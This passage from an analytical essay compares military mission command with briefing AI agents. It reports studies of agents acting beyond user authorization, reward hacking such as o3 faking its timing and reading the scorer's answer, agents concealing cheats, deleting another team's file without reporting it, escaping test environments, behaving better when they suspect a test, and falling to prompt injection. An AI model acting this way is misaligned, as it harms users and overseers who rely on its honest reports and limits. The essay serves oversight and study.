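Specifying the exact target made by far the most difference, so a user who can add only one detail should probably name the thing to be changed. The agents also asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but vagueness about the intended action had no consistent effect on how many they asked. The researchers suggest that a missing target gives the agent something definite to ask about, such as which of three branches the user meant. Someone who gives only a vague aim may therefore get the wrong result without being asked a question first.

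The last row is worrying because it suggests the agents did not become more careful when a mistake would do more harm. An army relies on subordinates to take this extra care without being told. The study used Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, and stronger models may do better. The middle row does not measure the effect of a purpose, because the researchers also used "intent" to mean which action the user wanted, and the vaguer versions contained hints that the system was live.

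Newer models still overreach. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues ran four models on 286 tasks in several configurations. The agents did something the user had not authorized in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. Rates ranged from 10.5 per cent for a configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 per cent for one of GLM 5.3. Longer reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3 per cent at the lower setting and 19.1 at the higher). Ordinary pressures in the task or its surroundings led to more overstepping (23.5 per cent) than malicious instructions did (17.6 per cent).

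Agents overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs in which they consulted the user before completing the task, and in 21.6 per cent of runs in which they didn't. Consulting probably prevented some overreach, because the simulated user refused any proposal that went beyond the instructions. But the difference doesn't prove this, since agents may have consulted more on tasks where they were less likely to overstep anyway. A brief that leads an agent to ask less needs to state the limits that the user would have given in reply.

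### The comparison that nobody has made

*Propensity Inference* (2026) comes close to testing the effect of telling an agent a task's purpose. It varied twelve features of a scenario across 23 models, including whether the instructions gave the model a goal. But it drew the goal at random from a list of eight, so the goal was not the reason for a particular task, and it found the differences between goals hard to interpret.

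Pu and colleagues removed several kinds of information separately. One kind, which they called context, was background such as business logic and who would receive the work. Without it, Claude Opus 4.5 still solved 91.7 per cent of the tool-use tasks, compared with 42.3 per cent without the goal. The 91.7 per cent figure seems to come from only about a dozen tasks. Background may also matter little when everything goes to plan.

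A direct test would give agents the same task with five different briefs:

1. The task alone, with the target named exactly.
2. The task and its purpose.
3. The task and its limits.
4. The task, its purpose and its limits.
5. The task and some true but useless background, as long as the purpose.

Comparing the second brief with the fifth would show whether stating the purpose does more than any extra text would. Comparing the fourth with the third would show whether stating the purpose still causes overreach when the limits are clear. Every brief should contain the same sentence about when to ask.

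The agents should then face some surprises that knowing the purpose helps them handle, some that it doesn't, and some runs with no surprise. For the agent moving customer records, the purpose was to give support staff each customer's full history. If the new database cuts long histories short, the agent can infer from that purpose that it should not switch over. If the password for the new database has expired, the purpose doesn't help and the agent should still ask. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses a similar control. It values missing information by how much it would change the agent's decision, and includes some information that would change nothing.

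An agent told the purpose of a task may ask fewer questions because the purpose answers them, or because it has become bolder and no longer asks even about the password. Both would look like improvements if testers counted only questions, so they would need to record check-ins, choices the user would accept, and actions outside the limits, as in the surprise test proposed earlier.

The experiment would be feasible, since it would take fewer runs than Zhang and colleagues carried out. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in overreach from 14 to 19 per cent, the testers would need about 860 independent runs per brief, or 4,300 for all five. They would also need a wide range of tasks, because repeated runs of one task are not independent.

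## What trust in a subordinate rests on

Mission command relies on trust that a subordinate is able to do the job and willing to do it honestly when nobody is watching. A brief covers what to do, why it matters and what to leave alone, but it can't give the subordinate that ability or willingness. The U.S. Army sees few quick ways to gain this trust.

### Trust between soldiers

According to the Army, trust grows mainly from demonstrated competence, from shared schooling, professional language, and experience, and from commanders who support their subordinates' decisions.

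Training, shared doctrine and familiarity help a commander in different ways when a subordinate acts out of sight. Suppose the company with the destroyed bridge has lost radio contact and sets off for the ford in its neighbour's area. The brigade commander knows none of this. But the company has crossed rivers at night in training, so the commander can assume it could cross one now. Its captain learned the same doctrine as everyone else, so the commander can guess that he will look for a ford, guard both banks and report in words the staff will understand. The commander has also worked with this captain before, and may remember that he tends to press on when he should wait.

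The commander's past conduct matters too. If the last officer who made an honest mistake lost his job for it, a captain who reaches a ruined bridge may stay there, or cross at a ford, lose two trucks and leave the loss out of his report. The Army expects subordinates to show more initiative when they believe their commander will accept and support the outcome. Neighbouring units also need to trust each other, since a company must decide whether to make room for another that arrives unexpectedly, without waiting for brigade to explain.

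The Army doesn't say how much each source contributes, and Shattuck found no sign that officers who had served longer under a commander were better at predicting what he wanted. Soldiers are also not always honest. *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the Army War College, reported that officers routinely certified training and inspections that had not taken place, because the Army demanded more than they had time to do. AI agents therefore don't have to be perfect to compare well with people. But an army can usually guess how its officers will fall short, and this is harder with agents.

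### Uneven competence

An officer who can plan a river crossing can almost certainly read a map, so commanders can infer easy skills from difficult ones. This inference often fails with AI agents. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) gives an example from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In all six attempts, Claude Mythos Preview solved a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours, but it failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

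METR summarizes an agent's ability as a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks on which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that an agent's reliability can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

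This unevenness makes a general score a poor guide to any particular job, but it makes a trial run more informative. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time on tasks in the mixed third. Before any trial, a new task of this length has a 50 per cent chance of success. If the agent succeeds once, its chance of succeeding at the same task again rises to 83 per cent, and after a second success to 90 per cent. If it had a 50 per cent chance on every task, a success in a trial would not change the odds of the next attempt. A user who wants an agent to move customer records overnight should therefore have it move a copy of a few thousand of them first.

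Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, proposes something similar for armies. He would treat results on individual tasks as certificates, so an agent qualified for one job would still have to qualify for the next. This seems sensible, though success on a tidy test may not carry over to messy work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, and it found that agents did worse on messier ones. It compares its human completion times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, because people who already know a company's systems would finish sooner. An agent with a long time horizon is therefore like a very capable newcomer, who may not know the organization's systems and routines.

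### Knowing the aim without sharing it

Officers go to the same schools partly so they understand what their commanders want. Current AI models usually understand ordinary requests well. A user seldom has to explain what a customer is, for example. But an agent can understand what a user wants and still do something else.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gave early evidence of this. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In one case METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a program that would run as fast as possible. The model wrote one that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to finish almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

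Across METR's larger collection of tasks, o3 cheated in only 0.7 per cent of runs, but on one research task it eventually cheated in every run. Telling it not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. When told that the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. METR also paid people to get the best scores they could on its tasks, and knew of only one who had cheated in this way. The comparison is a little unfair to o3, because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

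This is a serious problem for delegation by intent. A user can correct a misunderstanding by explaining the purpose again, but o3 had not misunderstood. METR attributes the cheating to training, in which developers reward high scores and cheating is an effective way to get them. Similarly, an army that promoted officers only on inspection results would probably end up selecting for skill at passing inspections.

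Newer models have the same fault to very different degrees. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. These are some of the results:

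| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide, so small differences in the table mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, for example, the true rate on these scenarios could be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. It would therefore be a mistake to trust or distrust "AI agents" as a group, just as no commander would rate all captains alike. Trust in one model shouldn't automatically extend to related models either, since Opus 5 cheated over three times as often as Opus 5.5.

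AI models sometimes break rules after reasoning about them. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. It defined cheating as going outside the scope of the task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibited, and all five models cheated at least once. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models and found that the model's written reasoning explicitly justified the cheating in 72 per cent of cases. The models often presented the cheat as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

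Firm instructions reduce cheating but don't end it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0 per cent with no warning to 8.5 per cent with the harshest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Four models cheated more when told not to, but each had only 23 runs per prompt, so this could be chance. Some of the remaining cheating also changed form, from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test. A rule against one shortcut can lead an agent to look for another, which is a reason to remove the shortcut itself where possible. When Thaman closed off some of the easy opportunities, cheating fell by 88 per cent and the models completed just as many tasks.

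### Shared experience and honest reports

Soldiers who train together learn what their commander rewards. AI agents that share a record of their work can also learn from one another, and sometimes they learn to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of them cheated too. The habit carried over when agents were given a new problem and an empty record. Of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, while the rate was 32 per cent among those who had earlier seen an empty record.

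Like people, agents also copy successful cheats. More surprisingly, 34 per cent of agents went on to cheat even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. A platoon that sees a sergeant punished for a false report will probably take it as a warning, but many of the agents seem to have treated the rejected cheat as something to try. A user running several agents should therefore delete a bad example from the shared files as well as marking it wrong.

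Commanders who stand by subordinates who make honest mistakes get more initiative and more truthful reports from them. An AI agent has no career to protect, so in principle it should admit mistakes more readily than a captain would. But *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models AISI caught cheating would not admit it when asked.

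Training may be partly responsible. METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a second model catches it cheating during training also rewards cheating that the second model misses, much as a commander who punishes every admitted error will hear about fewer of them. METR suggests fixing the flaw in the scoring whenever a model exploits it, without penalizing the model. Developers could also reward an agent for reporting plainly that it failed, though the earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that agents may then give up too readily on jobs they could do.

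### Many copies of one subordinate

Because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, using one copy to check another's work is a weak safeguard. Suppose an agent gets one job in 100 wrong, and a second agent, which redoes each job as a check, is wrong equally often. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about one job in 10,000. But if half of each agent's errors come from a flaw they share, both will be wrong on about one job in 200, and they will probably agree. Using a different model as the checker should help, but the errors still won't be entirely unrelated, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

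Cheating can spread from one copy to another as well as appear in all of them at once. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

A large advantage of identical subordinates is that a repair reaches all of them. If a developer finds that its model misreads a certain kind of date, it can correct every copy within days, whereas an army that discovers a gap in what its captains know has to retrain them all. Nichols gives the example of a missile force that retested everyone after one officer's misconduct exposed a wider problem. But a new version can bring new faults, so users have to test it again before they can rely on the old version's record.

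### Forged orders

Soldiers have long had to worry about false orders, and armies use passwords and codes to detect them. An officer can also recognize a voice on the radio, or question an order that doesn't fit the situation, such as a sudden one from brigade headquarters to march the company away from the enemy.

An AI agent has more trouble spotting the planted instructions mentioned earlier, which security researchers call prompt injection, because the user's brief and a stranger's web page both reach the model as text. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but a well-written forgery can still fool a model. In the case of the agent moving customer records, a customer could have typed into the address field that all records must also go to an outside server.

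Models differ widely in how well they resist such attacks. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best on Gray Swan's test, while attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time. The Gemini 4 models were only middling on cheating, however. A user needs to know both how well an agent resists attacks and how honest it is, since it can do well on one and badly on the other.

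A low success rate per attempt gives less protection than it seems to. Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models, either with forged instructions or by prompting them directly to ignore their safeguards. In the November 2026 contest, 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 attempts. Attackers can also practise on their own copy of a model until something works, then use it against every company that relies on the same model. An enemy who wants to deceive a captain has no exact copy of him to practise on. Access rights help here too, because the forged address does no harm if the agent cannot reach outside servers.

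### When the brief is wrong

The subordinate also has to trust the superior. Soldiers depend on their orders to describe the situation accurately, and agents depend on their briefs even more, because they often have little other information.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models being tested in security exercises had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three outside organizations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The description was wrong because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environments. The models took the real systems they encountered for part of the exercise.

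The false brief explains much of what the models did, since an action that is harmless in a simulation can be a crime outside it, but it doesn't fully excuse them. Under mission command, subordinates should notice when the situation no longer matches their orders. An agent that can reach the internet has good evidence that a brief saying it can't is wrong, and a careful subordinate would have stopped to ask about the mismatch.

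Other incidents that summer had a different cause. Also in July, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had left a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Faisal, the agents were looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer, so the incident was closer to the cheating described above than to a mistaken briefing. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents from both companies had taken unauthorized actions online during a British safety evaluation.

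Users can reduce the risk of a false brief by separating what they have checked from what they assume. An agent told "This is a test copy" may be careless with what is actually the live database. It would be better to write, "This should be a test copy. Confirm that before you change anything, and stop if you are unsure."

### Test records and logs

Agents lack much of what trust in a soldier depends on. But a developer can test an agent thousands of times before anyone relies on it and can record everything it does, neither of which is possible with a soldier.

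METR's standard evaluation has about 1,000 runs, six for each task, which is far more tests than a captain takes. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95 per cent confidence). A thousand runs without a disaster would therefore suggest a rate below 0.3 per cent. But in the earlier illustration of when an agent should check in, acting without asking was worthwhile only if the chance of disaster was below one in 5,000, and testers would need 15,000 runs without a disaster to show that.

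Even 15,000 runs would be reassuring only if the tests resembled the job, and this is often doubtful. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst record in Gray Swan's tests, yet it never edited a protected test in Zhang's much smaller rerun of the contradictory programming tasks. A company that had seen only Zhang's results might have trusted the model far too much. The tests may also be easier than the job. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cheated more on the harder versions. Thaman suggests that safety training works well only while the model can still find an honest solution. If so, a model with a good record on manageable jobs may still cheat when a job becomes impossible, which is when a commander's intent is supposed to be most useful.

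A commander usually learns what happened from the captain who was there, whereas a user can read a log of every command an agent ran and doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. In many cases, the user can also read the agent's reasoning. METR and OpenAI found in a small trial that software could detect o3's plans to cheat in its private reasoning, which was terse but readable.

Someone still has to find the important lines in a log. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent's help, looking for incidents like those of July. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. AISI warns that its automated monitor may miss some cheating and treats its figures as minimums. A complete log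 is a great help in an investigation, but it may not alert anyone in time.

### Teaching principles

Military schools teach the reasons behind rules as well as procedures. An officer who knows why an army protects prisoners can apply the rule to a case the manual doesn't cover. Training AI models on the reasons behind rules might similarly help them apply those rules to new cases.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 paper by Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives this idea some support. The researchers trained models to reason from a short set of written principles before acting. The principles prohibited covert action and deception, and required the models to report conflicts openly to people. They then tested the models in more than 180 situations that differed from those in training, and counted covert actions such as secretly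 breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. For o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

That is a large improvement in handling unfamiliar problems, which is what a professional education should produce. It is less clear how much of it came from understanding the principles and how much from just learning that covert action is forbidden. The training also didn't eliminate the behaviour, and the remaining rate of 0.4 per cent is still far above one in 5,000.

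Education can also go wrong. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways. Similarly, a cadet who learns that everyone fakes the fitness test may come to take other rules less seriously too. If models generalize from bad examples as readily as from good principles, developers need to teach them why they shouldn't cheat and also remove opportunities to cheat during training.

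### Whether models behave differently in tests

Schoen and colleagues also found that the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. They found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer and that its absence made them more common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognizing the test. This weakens every test record discussed here, because a model that can tell a test from real work could have an excellent record and still be untrustworthy.

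Soldiers also behave better when they expect an inspection, so commanders turn up unannounced and watch what their units do on operations. But soldiers rarely mistake an operation for an inspection, whereas the Claude models in the July incidents mistook real systems for a simulation. A model can behave better when it suspects that someone is checking its conduct, but worse when it believes that nothing is real. Testers therefore cannot assume they know whether their results make a model look better or worse than it really is.

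More realistic tests should help, although better models may get better at spotting them. Users can also build up a record from real work with little at stake. The agent that moves customer records could spend its first twenty nights on real but minor databases, with no permission to delete anything, while someone reads the logs each morning. The agent would have no test to detect, and if it got any records wrong, the company could restore them.

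## Plans to command military machines by intent

Some officers and researchers want to command robots and AI agents in war much as officers command soldiers, by giving them a purpose and leaving the method to them. One of their main reasons is that remote control depends on a radio link, which a capable enemy will try to cut. However, an attack on the wrong truck can't be undone, whereas a company can use a backup to restore customer records that an AI agent has lost.

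### Meaningful human command

The international debate over autonomous weapons has long centred on "meaningful human control". The term has no agreed definition, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes four elements that most versions share: operators know the weapon well enough to make informed decisions about it, they can intervene in time to redirect or stop it, its designers have tested it until it behaves predictably, and somebody is accountable for it from design to retirement.

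An operator who must be able to intervene at any moment needs a constant connection, which the enemy can disrupt, and has to keep pace with a machine that the army bought for its speed. Hepworth and other Australian researchers therefore propose "meaningful human command", in which the commander gives the machine an intent, limits and an acceptable level of risk, and the machine works out how to carry out the mission. The machine may also divide the mission and delegate parts to other machines.

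They illustrate the idea with a fictional story. A wounded soldier needs immediate surgery, but enemy missiles make it too dangerous to send aircraft, so the commander sends the soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one, and a slow one that is well hidden. The commander picks the second, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track. The detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle sends a message, but it fails to get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander later approves.

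Hepworth and colleagues use this story to revise an earlier assessment by Robert Bunker, a security expert who went through the U.S. Army's principles of mission command in 2020 and asked whether each could apply to armed robots. Bunker was sceptical. AUSA, the soldiers' association that published his paper, quotes him as writing that machines do not "understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". The two sets of verdicts are as follows:

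| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes |

The story is weak support for changing four verdicts, because the researchers made up both the problem and the machine's response. They also made the problem easy. On a one-hour journey, the commander's limit would be three minutes and the detour would take just over four, and the casualty stays stable throughout. It would be harder if the soldier started bleeding again and only the open route would reach a surgeon in time, at the risk of drawing fire on the rest of the unit. The commander's ranking would then favour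 the hidden route, but the purpose of the mission would favour the open one. A good sergeant might get this wrong, and the story gives no indication of what the vehicle would do.

Bunker thought that machines could follow simple orders but might struggle with broad ones that leave much unsaid. He was writing before AI models could handle long instructions in ordinary language, so upgrading mission orders to a "yes" now seems fair. A "yes" for intent and initiative still seems premature, because agents have sometimes understood what a user wanted and done something else.

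The "yes" for shared understanding has a different problem, which is that "functional confidence" describes how the commander feels about the machine. That feeling may have little to do with what the machine has understood. Hepworth and colleagues point out that researchers have measured only how well people understand machines, and that nobody has measured a machine's understanding or even properly defined it. One way to start measuring it would be to test agents with unexpected situations, as Shattuck tested company commanders.

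Both assessments rule out mutual trust because a machine cannot trust its commander. This matters less than it might seem, because a machine does not hold back for fear that its commander will punish an honest mistake. The commander's trust in the machine is harder to establish, and it can go wrong for reasons unrelated to performance. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its training. The soldiers could easily decide that it has grown fond of the sergeant and start treating it like the platoon's dog.

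Bunker's "yes" for competence should be limited to tasks the agent has passed, because AI agents' abilities are so uneven. The unanimous "yes" for risk acceptance is the least convincing verdict in the table. A vehicle can calculate that a route carries a 12 per cent chance of detection, probably better than a tired officer can. Deciding whether one soldier's life is worth a 12 per cent chance of drawing fire on thirty others requires a value judgement, and in the story the commander makes it. Agents may also fail to adjust for the stakes. Those that Ji and colleagues tested on maintenance jobs were no more careful when a mistake would do more harm.

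### How to tell a machine what you want

Before a commander can rely on a machine to interpret intent, someone has to state that intent in a form the machine can use. In *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?*, Kott and Alberts (2017) expected people to find it "difficult and infuriating" to be as formal and specific as machines need. People are vague about what they want, leave their assumptions unspoken and slant their priorities to suit themselves. Kott and Alberts thought machines, by contrast, would stick to formally stated goals and point out contradictions between them.

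A machine of this kind would have been useful at Gettysburg, where it might have sent back Lee's order to take the hill but avoid a general engagement. The prediction has held up only in part. Commanders can now write to an AI model in plain English, so they largely don't need formal language. They still have to be specific, since agents do much better when the instruction names the exact target. Kott and Alberts also expected machines to have no agendas of their own, which seems inconsistent with agents that tamper with their own scoring.

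**Advance control directives.** Another approach is to spend much more time on the instructions. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, introduced the term "advance control directive" in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), and Hepworth and colleagues later adapted it. Devitt was concerned with machines that act too fast or too slowly for people to supervise. A system that counters cyberattacks may act faster than anyone can follow. An underwater vehicle on a long patrol may do so little for weeks that anyone watching it stops paying attention. A commander cannot make responsible decisions as events unfold in either case.

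Devitt's solution borrows from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive stating which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to speak for themselves. A commander would likewise write an "advance control directive" before sending the machine out:

1. The commander, lawyers, engineers and other experts run the mission in simulation. They slow down the fast decisions and speed up the slow ones, so that people can judge each one at a human pace.
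2. They agree on what the machine may do, what it may not do, and which conditions trigger each action.
3. The commander signs a document covering these points, along with the expected terrain and weather, the legal limits, and the commander's own goals and attitude to risk. It also separates what the manufacturer answers for from what the commander does.
4. The machine keeps a record while out of contact and delivers it afterwards, so that others can compare what it did with what the commander authorized.

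The planners also have to consider what happens if the machine does nothing. In one of Devitt's examples, an uncrewed vessel on a secret mission passes a stranded boat with Australian citizens aboard. It could help them, but only by giving away its position. An order about the mission would probably not mention this situation, but a team working through scenarios for several days might think of it.

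Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. Studies have mostly failed to link care directives to better results for patients, because illnesses take unexpected turns and few people can discuss every possibility in enough depth. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, can be limited by their designers and cannot change their minds about the agreement or depart from the actions it allows. That is a fair assumption for a torpedo with fixed software, but not for AI agents built on language models, which have broken explicit rules after reasoning about them.

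An advance control directive is also less like mission command than its name suggests. Devitt expects orders for machines to set out many more options and decision paths than orders for people, who need room to interpret. This makes the directive closer to detailed command, with the detail supplied in advance. Devitt recalls Moltke's warning about plans and cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to a British disaster. The same objection applies to a directive when a situation arises that it doesn't cover. Such directives are probably most useful for narrow jobs, such as searching a collapsed mine, one of Devitt's examples.

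In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published by Breaking Defense in May 2026, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University propose building the commander's authority into the software. They object to systems in which a person only approves or vetoes the final strike, because by then the software has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets, and the person is choosing from the software's short list. Requiring approval at every earlier step would make the machine too slow to be useful.

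Annett and Giordano treat a machine's behaviour as a mixture of slow and fast parts, rather like the bass and treble in a recording. The slow parts are things that should hold throughout the mission, such as the commander's intent. The fast parts are reactions to whatever has just happened. A weighting function then turns each part up or down, as an equalizer does. If *A*(*f*) is the machine's own behaviour at frequency *f* and *W*(*f*) is the weight, and if the weights multiply as they do in an equalizer, the resulting behaviour is

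*S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) × *A*(*f*).

For example, suppose a drone's tendency to chase new targets has a strength of 0.6. Multiplying it by a weight of 0.25 would reduce it to 0.15, while a weight of 1 would leave the drone's tendency to stay on its original mission at full strength.

Annett and Giordano's criticism of last-minute approval is good, but their proposed remedy is still a sketch. They do not explain how to measure the frequency of a decision, or how to turn "save the casualty but stay hidden" into numbers, and they report no tests. How quickly information changes is also a poor guide to its importance. If a child runs in front of the target, the information is changing very fast, and the machine must give it full weight. Annett and Giordano would let the weights change with the context, which would solve this problem if the machine recognized the context correctly. But recognizing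 important changes in the situation is the hard part of disciplined initiative, and the equation does not make it easier.

### Agents as subordinates

Nichols thinks the problem lies partly in how the Pentagon talks about AI. A poster there urges staff to "use" it, and he objects that people use tools but command forces. He would put AI agents under commanders who give them missions and an intent and let them work when out of contact.

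His evidence comes from a hobby project. Since 2023 he has run dozens of agents on six graphics cards and a stack of small computers in his basement, where they look for underpriced AI hardware and buy it before resellers can. He reports that agents can act on an intent, and that he learned this by first failing at it. He acknowledges that the example is limited because he loses his own money when the agents fail, and no one else audits him.

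For the armed forces, he proposes a trial small enough to study. Half a dozen officers would each lead a unit of agents for a year, with ten people per unit: the commander, a deputy, a mission commander, a technical certifying officer, a lawyer and five noncommissioned officers. They would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force. Each unit would keep a record of its mission orders, the versions of its models, the tasks the agents set one another and every human intervention. This is one of the better ideas in the literature on commanding machines, because other people could check the record. The record would be more useful if some units ran the same missions with detailed orders, for comparison.

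Nichols bases part of his case on the word "respect" in a memorandum on AI in national security that President Trump signed in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command". Nichols argues that respect requires a choice between following a rule and breaking it, which subordinates have and tools lack. That reads too much into the phrase, since the memorandum also calls for AI systems to be steerable and controllable, qualities people usually ask for in equipment.

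Nichols has a more helpful comparison, the U.S. Army's mine-detection dogs. The Army classes the dogs as a specialized tool, yet it assigns dog teams missions and tracks their readiness. A dog can notice things its handler can't, act on its own for a while, and make mistakes, but it isn't held legally responsible when it misses a mine. Nichols concedes that AI agents are like this too. He writes that passing a task down a chain of agents does not pass on answerability for it.

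### Who answers for what the machine does

Under settled military doctrine, commanders who delegate authority to other people remain responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. Delegation therefore adds a second accountable person. If a battalion commander orders a company to take a village and the company shells a house full of civilians, the battalion commander answers for the order, for choosing and training the company commander, and for supervising the attack. The company commander answers for how he or she used the authority, for reporting honestly afterwards, and for obeying the law.

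Under American military law, soldiers must obey lawful orders and may presume that an order is lawful. But a superior's order does not excuse a crime if the soldier knew the order was unlawful, or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. A soldier who refuses an order risks a court later finding that it was lawful.

The massacre at My Lai in Vietnam on March 16, 1968 shows why the duty to refuse matters and how unreliable it is. American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers. Lieutenant William Calley told his court martial that he had followed his captain's orders, but the court convicted him of murder. Some soldiers in the company had refused to shoot. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of villagers, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had the villagers flown out. Most of the men neither refused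 nor intervened. The duty to refuse saved some people because a few of those present took it seriously without being asked to by their superiors.

Companies also train AI models to refuse some requests. Soldiers given a criminal order each decide whether to obey, and a few who object may be enough to stop or expose it, but copies of one model will tend to respond alike. If the model wrongly accepts the order, no copy is likely to object, and if it wrongly refuses a lawful order, a whole force may stop working in the middle of a battle.

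Someone also decides beforehand what the model will refuse, and every option for who decides has drawbacks. If the model's developer decides, a private firm can overrule elected leaders on military matters. The White House memorandum tries to prevent this by directing agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system the forces rely on. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, it also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. But if the chain of command decides, the machines' refusals no longer check it the way a soldier's conscience can in the rare case of a criminal order, because the person giving the order does not control the soldier's conscience.

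Nichols argues that a commander who fields an agent takes on the share of the blame that a human subordinate would have carried, including blame for tasks that agents gave one another and no person wrote. An army can retrain, relieve or punish a person who fails, but an agent has no career to end and no guilty mind for a court to find. Nichols puts agents under commanders so that "no human can hide behind what their agents did".

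This determines who loses their job after a disaster, but it may not be fair. According to Devitt, people are morally responsible only if they chose freely, understood the situation and could have foreseen the result. A commander who received a machine with a misleading test report did not understand the situation, and so does not meet these conditions. Devitt also warns that officers may be blamed when a decision goes wrong, even if their part in it had shrunk so much that they no longer really controlled it.

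Hepworth and colleagues doubt that there is a gap in responsibility, since a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a machine. They would hold the military unit accountable as a team. They are right that somebody chose to send the machine, but everyone in the chain can do a reasonable job and the machine can still kill the wrong people. A court can at least try a soldier who commits a crime that no superior could have foreseen. With a machine, there may be no one to try, and the state can only compensate the victims and withdraw the machine.

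Whoever made each decision should probably be responsible for it. The developer would answer for faults it concealed, the certifying officer for the tests, and the commander for sending the machine on a mission it had not qualified for. Devitt's directive and Nichols's ten-person unit both make this easier by recording who decided what, but no record can replace a subordinate on the spot who might have refused.

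### The American rules

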